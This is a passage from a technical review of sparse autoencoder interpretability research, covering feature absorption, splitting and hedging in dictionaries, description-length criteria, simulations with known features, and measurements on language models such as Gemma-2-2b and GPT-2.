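An alternative to counting active latents is to count the bits needed to communicate them. Suppose there are five parents with five children each, and exactly one of the 25 children is active, each equally often. Naming the child directly takes

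$$\log_2 25\approx4.64\text{ bits}.$$

Naming the parent and then the child takes

$$\log_2 5+\log_2 5\approx4.64\text{ bits}.$$

The direct and hierarchical descriptions are equally long because a child determines its parent, so the bits used to name the parent are saved when naming the child. This also holds for unequal frequencies, with average code lengths in place of the logarithms. But L0 counts one latent for the direct description and two for the hierarchical one.

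Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose using bits to choose between autoencoders. Their MDL-SAE, named after the principle of minimum description length, is the autoencoder with the shortest code among those that keep the loss below a chosen limit. For $L_0$ active latents out of $D$, with $B$ bits for the strength of each, they give the approximate upper bound

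$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B+\log_2 D).$$

This penalises very large dictionaries, because identifying an active latent takes more bits when there are more to choose from. For an autoencoder trained on GPT-2, with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, the bound is 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw activations would take 5,376. At the sparse extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for that case, but they appear to have multiplied the two terms in the bracket. Adding them gives about 2,006, which is still more than 1,405, so their conclusion stands.

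They also trained autoencoders on handwritten digits from MNIST and compared the ones that had the same reconstruction error. Wide, very sparse dictionaries learned latents that resembled whole digits, while narrow, dense ones learned small fragments. A dictionary in between gave the shortest code, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share. So minimising description length can prevent a dictionary from memorising combinations, at least in this small example.

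However, it does not automatically restore a missing parent. Ayonrinde and colleagues compute the code length of each latent separately and then sum them, so that each latent can be interpreted on its own. For the running example, the table compares this rule with a code that uses both implication and exclusion. Strengths are fixed, so they take no bits.

| | Expected L0 | Bits, latents coded separately | Bits, using the hierarchy |
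|---|---|---|---|
| Five whole children | 0.25 | 1.43 | 1.39 |
| Parent plus specific parts | 0.50 | 2.24 | 1.39 |

If each latent is coded separately, the whole-child latents give the shorter description, just as they give the lower L0. If the code uses the hierarchy, the two descriptions are equally long. The Apollo Research post says that the four coloured shapes have a shorter description as four composed latents than as colours and shapes, but this also depends on the code, since picking one of four composed latents takes 2 bits and so does picking one of two colours and one of two shapes.

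Ayonrinde and colleagues compare a hierarchical code with a conventional autoencoder that has one latent for birds and another for all other animals. They propose sending "animal" first, and then "bird" only if there is an animal. With "animal" at 25% and "bird" at 5%, this reduces the description length from 1.008 to 0.992 bits. They show that the hierarchical code is shorter for any rates in this two-latent example. With five exhaustive children, however, it is longer if it encodes each child as a separate yes-or-no choice, taking 1.71 bits compared with 1.43 for five whole-child latents. It reaches 1.39 bits only by using the constraint that exactly one of the five must be active when there is an animal.

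Their rule for unwanted splitting has a similar limit. It compares the description length of separate latents for two features with that of three mutually exclusive latents, one for each feature alone and one for both. If "animal" and "dog" were independent, the separate latents would have the shorter description, at 1.098 bits against 1.119. When "dog" implies "animal", the exclusive code needs only "dog" and "animal other than a dog", and its description length falls to 1.008 bits. Minimising description length, measured this way, therefore favours absorption too.

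### When the parent replaces the children

In HiPACE, Zhang and colleagues ask when a dictionary should keep the parent and drop the children. They use "absorption" to mean that the parent direction replaces the child latents and the dictionary loses the differences between the children. Chanin and colleagues use the same word for the reverse.

Their artificial data start from a unit vector $v$ and $K$ unit vectors $r_i$, all at right angles to one another. The child directions are $u_i=v+\alpha r_i$, where $\alpha$ sets how much the children differ. Each child is active independently with probability $p$. An input with $k$ active children adds up their directions, which gives

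$$x=k\,v+\alpha\sum_{i\in S}r_i,$$

where $S$ is the set of active children. The parent direction therefore grows stronger with every active child. A dictionary pays the squared error plus $\lambda$ for each active latent. If it has all the child directions and fires one latent for each active child, the reconstruction is exact and costs $\lambda k$. If it has only $v$ and fires that latent at strength $k$, it loses every specific part and costs $\alpha^2k+\lambda$. The parent alone is at least as cheap when

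$$\lambda(k-1)\ge\alpha^2k,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \lambda\ge\lambda_c=\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}\quad\text{for }k\ge2.$$

The boundary is $2\alpha^2$ for two active children and $1.5\alpha^2$ for three, and it approaches $\alpha^2$ as the number of active children grows. For one active child ($k=1$), the condition becomes $0\ge\alpha^2$, which cannot hold if the children differ. Exclusive siblings always have $k=1$, so the parent alone never beats whole-child latents in this comparison, however strong the penalty. The proof restricts $k$ to at least 2, but the main statement of the theorem omits this restriction.

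The theorem compares two strategies and not every possible code. Zhang and colleagues also consider a mixture, with the parent and some of the specific parts, and show that when it uses more than one but fewer than $k$ latents it never beats both pure strategies at once. But a child dictionary has another option, which is to fire fewer latents than there are active children. For $k=2$, one child latent at a suitable strength leaves an error of

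$$\alpha^2\,\frac{2+\alpha^2}{1+\alpha^2},$$

which is always less than the parent's $2\alpha^2$. With $\alpha=1$, the errors are 1.5 and 2. Since both options use one latent, the parent alone is not the best code even for two active children. The formula is correct for the comparison that Zhang and colleagues make, but it is not a general boundary for optimal dictionaries.

They checked the boundary on 30 combinations of $K$ and $\alpha^2$, with 64 dimensions, $p=0.3$ and 20,000 samples each. For each combination, they found the penalty at which using the parent gave the lower loss on half of the samples with at least two active children. This penalty was within 5.3% of the prediction in every case. The test mainly checks the arithmetic, because it computes the losses of the same two strategies and does not train a dictionary. A more informative test used trained TopK autoencoders, and the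 predicted transition was correct to within one step of the latent budget in 12 of 16 cases. The other four cases all had 16 children, and their dictionaries kept the parent along with some specific parts.

### HiPACE in a language model

Zhang and colleagues then studied Pythia-160m, a small open language model, using public TopK autoencoders trained on it. They built families from WordNet, with a general noun as the parent and single-token words as the children. For each family, they measured how closely the autoencoder's decoder directions matched a direction for the parent, and subtracted the average match for the children. The theory predicts a smaller gap in families with a higher boundary $\lambda_c$, and therefore a negative correlation between the two. They controlled for the number of children in each family.

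| | Layer 6 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 families used to develop the measure | −0.681 | −0.933 |
| New families | −0.605 | −0.914 |

They fixed the measure before scoring the new families. After filtering, 75 families remained at layer 6 and 41 at layer 11. They also replaced the true children with children from other families 500 times. None of these random groupings gave a correlation as strong as the real one at either layer ($p=0.002$, the lowest value that 500 draws allow). The correlation is therefore unlikely to come from family size or to hold for arbitrary groups of words. But the random groups didn't match the real ones on word frequency, depth in WordNet, decoder length and spelling similarity all at once, so these could still explain part of the correlation.

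This measure replaced a preregistered test in which Zhang and colleagues gave the model one child at a time and recorded how often the strongest latent was the family's most common one. They had committed to a correlation of −0.6 or lower as a pass, but the result was +0.41, and the test also failed on Pythia-410m, with +0.49. They traced the positive correlations largely to family size, since one latent is more likely to dominate by chance in a small family, and they call the original endpoint falsified. The new families do protect the second measure against overfitting, but its parent direction is the family average at layer 6 and a principal component at layer 11. At layer 11 the average did no better than random groupings ($p=0.108$).

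The theorem is about the number of children active at once, $k$, but words in a WordNet family are mostly alternatives at a single token. In the preregistered test $k$ was 1 by design, so the theorem would never have favoured the parent. Zhang and colleagues substituted the family size $K$ for $k$, and acknowledge that this is a modelling choice. In the later analysis they controlled for $K$, so the correlations mostly reflect how much the children differ. These correlations provide little evidence for the factor $k/(k-1)$, which distinguishes the formula from the simpler idea that similar children are easier to merge.

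The researchers varied $k$ directly by combining the stored activations of one to four children and passing the result through the autoencoder. Activity along the parent direction rose with the number of children, with a correlation of 0.96 at layer 6. Simple addition would produce nearly the same result, because each child adds another copy of anything the children share.

The interventions give more direct evidence about whether later layers use the parent direction. Zhang and colleagues added a family's parent direction to the model's activation at layer 6 and measured the change in the parent category's logit relative to alternatives.

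| Change to the activation | Median shift in the logit margin |
|---|---|
| Add the parent direction | +0.0523 |
| Add a child direction | +0.0523 |
| Add the parent direction with its sign reversed | −0.0474 |
| Add a random direction | −0.0003 |
| Remove the parent direction | −0.0086 |

The effect depends on the direction and its sign, but it is small. A shift of 0.0523 raises the odds by about 5%. The parent and child directions had the same effect. This would happen if later layers read $v$, which both directions contain, but also if they read whole children and the parent direction is only their average. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect belongs to the family's subspace and not to a unique parent direction. They propose orthogonalised interventions, which would change the two parts separately.

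## Simulated dictionaries with known features

In a simulation, the experimenter decides what the features are, whereas it may be unclear whether "animal" is a feature of a language model. The experimenter chooses each feature's direction and how often it is active, adds up the directions of the active features, and trains an autoencoder on the sums. The experimenter can then compare each latent with the features that produced the data.

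### Four features and four latents

Chanin and colleagues tested their proof on an autoencoder that learned its own weights. The four features were orthogonal unit vectors in 50 dimensions. As in the running example, "animal" was active on 25% of inputs and the other three features on 5% each, always at strength 1. They trained the autoencoder, which had four latents and an L1 penalty, on 100 million samples. When the features were independent, it learned one latent for each, and the encoder and decoder directions both matched the true directions.

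They then made one of the rarer features ("dog") fire only alongside "animal", without changing its overall rate. Training alone now produced the fully absorbing weights that the proof had to assume, and the "animal" latent did not fire on dogs. The two features that remained independent still had clean latents. Only the joint probabilities differed between the two runs, so the implication from "dog" to "animal" must have caused the absorption.

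The proof also assumes fixed strengths and no exceptions. When Chanin and colleagues relaxed either assumption, the "animal" latent fired weakly on dogs instead of not at all. The table gives the activations on an input with both features at strength 1.

| | "Animal" latent | "Dog" latent | Share $\delta$ absorbed | $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict implication | 0 | 1.42 | 1 | 1.41 |
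| Parent's strength varies | 0.22 | 1.27 | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| 5% of dogs without an animal | 0.67 | 1.05 | 0.33 | 1.05 |

The last two columns compare the simulation with the theory. The absorbed share is 1 minus the activation of the "animal" latent, and $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ is the activation calculated earlier for a "dog" latent with a unit-length decoder. The prediction is within about 0.01 of the simulation in every row, so the family of weights in the proof describes these trained autoencoders well once the decoders have unit length.

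This also explains why the "animal" latent's response to a dog depends on how strongly the parent feature is active. The "dog" latent always adds about 0.78 of the animal direction, and the "animal" latent adds the rest. If the parent's strength drops to 0.90, the rest is 0.12, which is the activation that Chanin and colleagues report. At 0.75 nothing is left to add, so the "animal" latent doesn't fire even though the animal feature is active.

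When some dogs appear without an animal, the trained weights differ from the proof in one respect. On a dog alone, the "dog" latent fired at 0.95 instead of 1.05. This value minimizes the reconstruction error, because the multiple of $r+0.33v$ closest to $r$ has length $1/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}=0.95$. To fire more weakly without an animal, the "dog" encoder needs a small component of $v$ and a negative bias that stops the latent from firing on other animals. A stronger L1 penalty can still make the absorption complete. In a separate run with the same rate of exceptions, raising the L1 coefficient from 0.005 to 0.02 reduced the activation of the "animal" latent on dogs from 0.61 to 0.

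The twelve-feature BatchTopK simulation described earlier produced the same pattern of encoder and decoder directions. Chanin and colleagues give its budget as two active latents per input in the text but twelve in the plot's caption. Two is more plausible, since a budget of twelve would remove the sparsity pressure that causes absorption.

### Tied weights and spare latents

Tying the encoder to the decoder prevented absorption in the four-feature simulation, as the theory predicts, and also when ten features shared nine dimensions. But *Broken Latents*, a blog post that continues these simulations, reports that tied autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, still showed patterns that resembled absorption. The simulations had exactly one latent per feature, but nobody knows how many features a language model has, so nobody can match the number of latents to it.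 The next step was therefore to vary the number of latents.

An autoencoder with more latents than features can merge features even when they are independent. *Broken Latents* trained an untied autoencoder with eight latents on four features, each active on 20% of inputs. Two latents died, one duplicated another, and one learned the combination of two features. When both of those features were active, only the combination latent fired. An L1 penalty rewards this kind of merging when there is a spare latent. A tied autoencoder learned the four features, and its other four latents died. This happened even when one of the features was the parent of two others.

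### Latents for combinations

Composition does not require spare latents if the features always come in pairs. Suppose every input has a colour, red or blue, and a shape, circle or triangle, and all four pairs are equally common. The 2022 toy network, with two hidden dimensions, stores such data by placing red opposite blue and circle opposite triangle. An autoencoder trained on the hidden layer could reconstruct every input from four latents, one for each attribute value.

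In simulations with colour and shape attributes, sparse autoencoders usually learned latents for combinations, such as "red circle", rather than for the individual attributes. The directions of these latents lie on the diagonals between the attribute directions. When the colour and the shape always had the same strength, only one of five autoencoders found even a single attribute direction. When the two strengths varied independently, the autoencoders learned the combinations even more cleanly. Penalizing similar decoder directions didn't help.

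The L1 penalty explains this preference. The table gives the expected L1 norm of an exact reconstruction, assuming that attribute directions are orthogonal, decoders have unit length, and strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

| | Attribute latents | Combination latents |
|---|---|---|
| Both attributes, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Both attributes, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
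| 75% of inputs with one attribute only | 0.63 | 0.77 |

A commenter on these simulations objected that the combinations may not be a mistake. The autoencoder only receives points in a plane, which many pairs of axes describe equally well, and nothing in the data indicates which pair the experimenter intended. The objection is convincing when the strengths are equal, because all the points then lie on four rays, each of which is a combination, and no input is red without also having a shape. It is too strong when the strengths are independent, since the points then fill a square whose sides are parallel to the original axes. In that case the data contain some evidence of the attributes, but the L1 penalty still favours the diagonals.

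The objection is weakest when most inputs have only one attribute. "Red" then occurs by itself, and the attribute latents have the lower penalty. Autoencoders trained on such data found the attributes more often, but not reliably. Since the objective favours the attributes here, the failures probably happened because training stopped at a worse solution.

### Too few latents

A dictionary for a language model is more likely to have too few latents than too many. *Broken Latents* simulated the first case with 20 orthogonal features and five latents. The more common features were weaker, so features of intermediate frequency contributed most to the reconstruction error. When all features were independent, tied and untied autoencoders both learned exactly the five features whose omission would have increased the error most.

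The tied autoencoder failed when the features were dependent. One of the 15 omitted features became the parent of two learned features, so it was active whenever either child was. Both children's latents then included part of the parent. Each latent also included a negative component of the other child, probably because the reconstruction would otherwise contain too much of the parent when both children were active.

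A clean latent for a feature of fixed strength has one typical activation, but a mixed latent had four, depending on which of the two children were active with the parent. The post describes a method based on this difference, which trains each latent to ignore inputs on which it fires below 70% of its recent maximum. The method recovered the five features in the first simulation. But when the parent was the feature with the largest expected error, the autoencoder learned clean latents for the children and none for the parent. The method hasn't worked well on language models, where the different levels of activation probably overlap.

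In the most extreme case, the autoencoder had a single latent for four features. The parent was active on 30% of inputs, each of its two children on 40% of the inputs where the parent was active, and an unrelated feature on 20% of all inputs. The latent learned the parent plus some of both children, rather than the parent alone, and nothing of the unrelated feature. Tied and untied autoencoders gave almost the same result, with nearly identical encoder and decoder directions.

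### Why a single latent mixes features

In their later work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues explain this mixing by the reconstruction error. Suppose that one latent has to represent both "animal" and "dog", and that it fires at 1 on every animal. The activation is $v$ on 80% of animals and $v+r$ on the other 20%, but the decoder can add only one fixed vector. The vector with the lowest squared error is the average,

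$$0.8\,v+0.2\,(v+r)=v+0.2\,r .$$

With $v$ as the decoder, the error is 1 on every dog, or 0.05 on average over all inputs. With $v+0.2r$, it is 0.64 on dogs and 0.04 on other animals, or 0.04 on average over all inputs. The latent fires equally strongly on the same inputs in both cases, so the sparsity penalty is the same for both decoders.

When they trained a one-latent autoencoder on data with these rates, its encoder and decoder each contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. This ratio is slightly above 0.2 and close to the 0.24 calculated earlier for a tied autoencoder. An encoder that includes some of $r$ fires more strongly on dogs, so dogs have more influence on the choice of decoder.

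The same calculation covers other kinds of dependence if the autoencoder has a decoder bias. Let the latent fire at 1 whenever feature 1 is active. The best bias contains feature 2 at its rate on inputs without feature 1, and the best decoder makes up the difference:

$$P(s_2=1\mid s_1=1)-P(s_2=1\mid s_1=0).$$

| Relation | Rate of feature 2 with feature 1 | Rate of feature 2 without feature 1 | Feature 2 in the latent's decoder |
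|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Feature 2 implies feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Chanin and colleagues simulated these rates, with feature 1 active on 25% of inputs. The trained latents had the predicted sign in every row, although a strong L1 penalty changed the result for positive correlation. With independent features, the latent contained no feature 2, but the bias contained it at a strength of 0.2. Chanin and colleagues compare the bias to a feature that is always on, which would make it the parent of every other feature. A dictionary can therefore hedge through its bias even if all its features are independent.

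Of the three dependent cases, a stronger L1 penalty prevented mixing only with positive correlation, where the latent was mixed at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but clean at 0.1. An encoder with a positive component of feature 2 also tends to fire on inputs that contain only feature 2, and a strong penalty discourages these extra firings. Under implication, no input contains only feature 2, and with negative correlation, the extra component suppresses firings, so the penalty doesn't discourage mixing in either case.

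For the tied latent analysed earlier, the amount of mixing depends on how often the parent occurs without the child. If the parent is active alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 10%, the best direction is about 17° from $v$, and using it instead of $v$ lowers the error from 0.10 to 0.07. If the rates are swapped, the best direction is about 40° from $v$, and the error falls from 0.30 to below 0.05.

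With a second latent, the autoencoder recovered both correlated features exactly, whether the correlation was positive or negative, and even at the weak penalty that had allowed hedging with a single latent. A second latent also ends the hedging between a parent and its child, but the sparsity penalty can then cause absorption.

### Absorption and hedging compared

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
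| Cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Dependence required | Parent and child | Any correlation |
| Latents | One for each feature | Too few for both features |
| In a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |
| Child's direction in the parent's encoder | Negative | Positive |
| Child's direction in the parent's decoder | None | Positive |

The last two rows assume a parent and child, and a negative correlation would reverse the signs for hedging. Comparing a latent's encoder and decoder can therefore help researchers distinguish absorption from hedging without knowing the features. But both can occur in the same dictionary, because it may have latents for some of a parent's children and not for others.

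Hedging and absorption have opposite signs in the encoder, so the two errors might cancel. Chanin and colleagues tried this with a Matryoshka autoencoder, in which the first few latents must also reconstruct the input on their own. Those latents behave like a narrow dictionary, so they are less prone to absorption but more prone to hedging. In a simulation with one parent and three equally common children, giving the narrow part a weight of 0.25 in the loss made the latents nearly perfect. However, training started from the correct solution, so the result shows that the weights stay close to it, not that training would find it. When the children were active on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single weight worked for all three. The best compromise left slight hedging for the most common child and slight absorption for the rarest.

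### Looking for hedging in language models

The features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging by widening a dictionary. If an old latent contains part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature gets its own latent. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b for 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and continued for another 250 million. For comparison, they trained a copy without the added latents on the same additional tokens. They measured how much of the difference between the old latents' decoder directions in the two versions lay within the space spanned by the new latents, and subtracted the result for 64 random directions. They used decoders because absorption leaves the parent's decoder unchanged.

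This hedging degree was highest in narrow dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as the width rose to 65,536 but never reached zero. The layer and the number of active latents affected it much less. BatchTopK autoencoders had more hedging than those with an L1 penalty, which fits the simulation where the penalty discouraged positive mixing.

However, the trend with width is partly a result of how the measure is calculated. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half but one of 65,536 by only 0.1%. Most old latents in the larger dictionary would be unrelated to any new one, which lowers the average even if hedging is equally common. Random directions are also a weak baseline, because language-model activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both the new latents and ordinary changes in the old ones may favour the high-variance directions.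 Latents from another dictionary trained on the same activations would make a stricter comparison.

In one case study, a single latent added to a dictionary of 8,192 came to fire on stylesheets linked in web pages. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link stylesheets and other resources. A general latent for "rel" would change in this way if it had mixed in part of the attribute's most common use, linking stylesheets. But this is only one pair, chosen because it had the largest change.

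They also tested the balanced Matryoshka design on Gemma-2-2b, with dictionaries of 32,768 latents in five nested levels and ten training runs per setting. Giving each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one scored better than both equal weights and an ordinary autoencoder on sparse probing, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). Sparse probing tests how well a few latents detect a labelled concept, and TPP tests whether removing the latents for one concept leaves other concepts intact. Scores on a related measure, spurious correlation removal (SCR), were instead better with larger weights for the narrow levels, and they could not fully explain the disagreement.

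The disagreement may come from the scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested the same measures and found that TPP and SCR both fell during training when the test removed 500 latents, as if training made the dictionary worse. When the test removed 50 latents, TPP scores for a single unchanged dictionary varied by 23% between random seeds. Averaging over ten training runs reduces this kind of noise but doesn't correct a measure that tracks something other than dictionary quality. Sparse probing was more repeatable, although its standard version could not clearly separate similar Matryoshka designs in Chanin's tests. The improvement from balancing is therefore more certain in the simulation than in the language model.

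### A benchmark with 16,384 features

Four features are too few to compare the designs used on language models, so *SynthSAEBench* uses a much larger fixed data set, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 form 128 trees. Each tree has three levels below the root, and every parent has four mutually exclusive children. A child is stronger when its parent is stronger. The remaining 5,504 features belong to no tree. Individual features are active on between 0.05% and 40% of inputs, with weak random correlations between them, and an average input has 34 active features. The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents, because a dictionary for a language model probably also has fewer latents than there are features.

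A dictionary of that size has room for every feature on the top three levels of the trees and about a sixth of those on the bottom level. Many parents therefore have children without latents, which makes hedging more likely. Higher in the trees, there are enough latents for absorption.

Two scores compare the latents with the true features. One pairs each latent with a different feature and averages the absolute cosines between their directions. The other, F1, treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and combines precision (the share of the latent's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent fires on).

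Matryoshka autoencoders did best on both scores at most sparsity levels, despite reconstructing the activations poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent, performed about equally well and ranked below Matryoshka. Matching pursuit autoencoders had the best reconstruction but matched the features poorly. They choose latents one at a time and subtract each latent's contribution before choosing the next. Packing the same features into fewer dimensions improved their reconstruction but made them match the features worse. They seem to use accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error, so a better reconstruction doesn't imply better latents.

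The dictionaries' best F1 was only about 0.88. Supervised linear probes, trained on the same activations with the correct labels, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The dictionaries therefore miss some information that a linear detector can recover. Allowing more active latents didn't close the gap, because it raised recall but lowered precision.

The data may somewhat favour Matryoshka autoencoders. Their nested parts contained 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and the first three sizes equal the numbers of features in the top three levels of the trees. Someone training on a language model would not know how many features each level has. But the Matryoshka design also matched the features best in a variant with two children per parent and six levels below the root, where the sizes correspond less closely.

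The hierarchy's share of the remaining error is less clear. Stronger random correlations reduced F1 only slightly, and *SynthSAEBench* suggests that superposition and hierarchy probably hide their effect. *SynthSAEBench* tests deeper trees but does not remove the trees altogether, so it has no direct comparison with the same features firing independently. The four-feature simulation includes this comparison, but has neither superposition nor a shortage of latents.

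*SynthSAEBench* describes itself as a lower bound, arguing that a design that fails when every feature is a direction is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument holds only if the simulation is easier than a language model in every respect that matters. By the paper's own estimate, the simulated features overlap more than trillions of random directions would in the largest current models, so the simulation may be harder than those models in at least one respect. The ranking of designs is more useful than their scores because it changed little when the experimenters varied the correlations, the rates and the depth of the trees. One exception was a variant with highly variable feature strengths, where the standard L1 autoencoder matched the directions best.

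Researchers can also use known features to check whether the scores used on language models are meaningful. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on this benchmark (five designs at seven levels of sparsity) and compared their scores on artificial versions of the usual tests with how well they had recovered the features. When SCR removed many latents, the autoencoders that had recovered the features less well scored higher.

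## Absorption and splitting measured in language-model dictionaries

There is no list of true features to check a language-model dictionary's latents against, so researchers have shown splitting by comparing dictionaries of different sizes. They have measured absorption by comparing latents with an easily checked property of words, the first letter.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the same one-layer transformer, which had 512 neurons. In wider dictionaries, families of related latents replaced single ones. For example, one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, became three in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.

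Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, doubt that splitting ever ends in a final list of features. They trained eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and compared them by "stitching", which meant inserting a latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent had added information, and if it rose, the smaller dictionary already represented that information and the reconstruction now contained it twice.

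Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues instead counted a latent as new if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller dictionary. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 (43%) were new compared with the dictionary of 768. One of them fired on "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the new latents to the smaller dictionary lowered its error by almost 10%, about half of the gap between the two dictionaries. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, only 6% of latents counted as new, so most of the 43% comes from the difference in width.

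The other latents resembled one or more latents in the smaller dictionary. Swapping them in for their counterparts almost always reduced the number of active latents, as expected if specific latents replace combinations of general ones. The effect on the error is less clear, because the swaps lowered it on average according to the main text but generally raised it according to a caption in the appendix.

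The threshold also does not cleanly separate new latents from split ones. Suppose the smaller dictionary has a latent for $v$ ("animal") and the larger one has a latent for $u_{dog}=v+r_{dog}$. If $v$ and $r_{dog}$ are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between the two latents is 0.71, barely enough for "dog" to count as a version of "animal". If $r_{dog}$ is 3% longer than $v$, "dog" counts as new, although it still contains all of $v$. Leask and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.4 for two dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. At that threshold, $r_{dog}$ could be 2.2 times as long as $v$ and "dog" would still count as a version of "animal". The 43% is therefore the share of latents without a close match, which is not quite the share of concepts that the smaller dictionary lacks.

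### Taking "Einstein" apart

Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in smaller dictionaries, which suggests that they were compositions. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of another autoencoder. The original dictionary had 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 and used an average of four to rebuild each decoder direction.

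A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby broke down into sports, Ireland, sports leagues and words starting with R. To check such results on a larger scale, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked it which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

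The matching test was fairly easy because the four wrong options were random latents, and the descriptions of the meta-latents came from examples that could include those of the correct latent. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the decomposition misses almost half of what distinguishes the latents.

The decomposition doesn't show that the model builds "Einstein" from these parts either. There were 21 decoder directions for every meta-latent, so the meta-SAE had to find directions that many of them share, and any set of overlapping vectors has such directions. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, and the general latents of a small dictionary are ambiguous in the same way. Still, absorption should leave a shared part in the decoder, because an absorbing "dog" latent has the decoder direction $r+\delta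 v$. The capital E in "Einstein" could have come from absorption in this way.

### Why first letters

Chanin and colleagues chose first letters, a tidy hierarchy in language, because the labels don't depend on judgments about what counts as a concept. Gemma-2-2B also names the first letter correctly for most tokens. They prompted the model with a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word without its answer. They then recorded the activation at the new word.

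They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and tested it on the other 20%. Each probe was a logistic regression that predicts the letter from the activation. They then looked for the latent closest to each probe in the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For most letters, one or two latents were clearly closer than the rest. Choosing the latent that best predicted the letter by itself gave nearly the same results.

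No dictionary's letter latents performed as well as the probes. The latents had high precision but low recall at low L0, and high recall but low precision at high L0. Average F1 was highest with 25 to 50 active latents in layers 0–12 and with 50 to 100 in later layers. The best L0 varied by letter, and latents for rare letters such as Z did best in the sparsest dictionaries.

Low recall is consistent with absorption. If the "dog" latent absorbs the parent direction completely, the "animal" latent has perfect precision but a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89. However, a latent with too high a firing threshold would also miss many tokens, so recall alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

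### The latent that misses "short"

In one dictionary, for layer 3 with 59 active latents per token, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most S words but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly. Latent 1085 fired on "short" and its variants, such as "SHORT".

The decoder direction of latent 1085 had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. (The comparison must be with latent 6510's activation on other words, since it is silent on "short".)

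Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model used this component. They set each latent to zero in turn and measured how far the logit of the correct letter fell relative to the average logit of the wrong letters. Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced this margin by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect of even 0.5. After they removed the probe direction from latent 1085's decoder, setting the latent to zero had no significant effect. The model therefore relied on the S component of latent 1085, and the part specific to "short" didn't matter for the answer.

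This separates $v$ from $r$, which the experiments on animal categories did not do. It shows that later layers use the S direction when the prompt asks for a letter, so latent 6510's failure to activate on "short" is a real omission for this task. A defender of whole-child latents could not argue that researchers imposed the category "starts with S" on the data.

The small cosine also helps to explain why the parent is so easy to absorb. If the probe direction is $v$, a cosine of 0.12 means that the rest of latent 1085's direction is about eight times as long as its S part. With unit-length decoders, separate latents for a parent part of length 1 and a specific part of length $R$ have an L1 penalty of $1+R$, and a single latent has a penalty of $\sqrt{1+R^2}$. The saving is

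$$1+R-\sqrt{1+R^2},$$

which is 0.59 for parts of equal length but 0.94 for $R=8.3$. In the second case, absorption removes almost the entire cost of representing the parent.

### Counting splits and absorptions

To measure absorption across whole dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues first had to separate it from harmless splitting. They trained probes on the best $k$ latents for a letter, increasing $k$ one at a time. If an additional latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. In one layer-0 dictionary, adding a second latent for the letter L raised F1 by about 0.08, because one latent detected lowercase l and the other capital L. Further latents added less than 0.01 each. The letter N had no such jump. Splits were more common in sparser dictionaries.

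They then counted a token as a case of absorption if it met all of these conditions:

1. The probe classifies the token correctly, but every latent in the split is silent.
2. Among the active latents, the one with the largest effect on the model's answer has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.
3. Its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens with that letter that the probe classifies correctly. If a letter had more than 200 missed tokens, they tested a random sample of 200. They estimated the effects with integrated gradients, an approximation that is faster than setting each latent to zero. They chose the thresholds after looking at examples, and report that any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work as well as 1.0.

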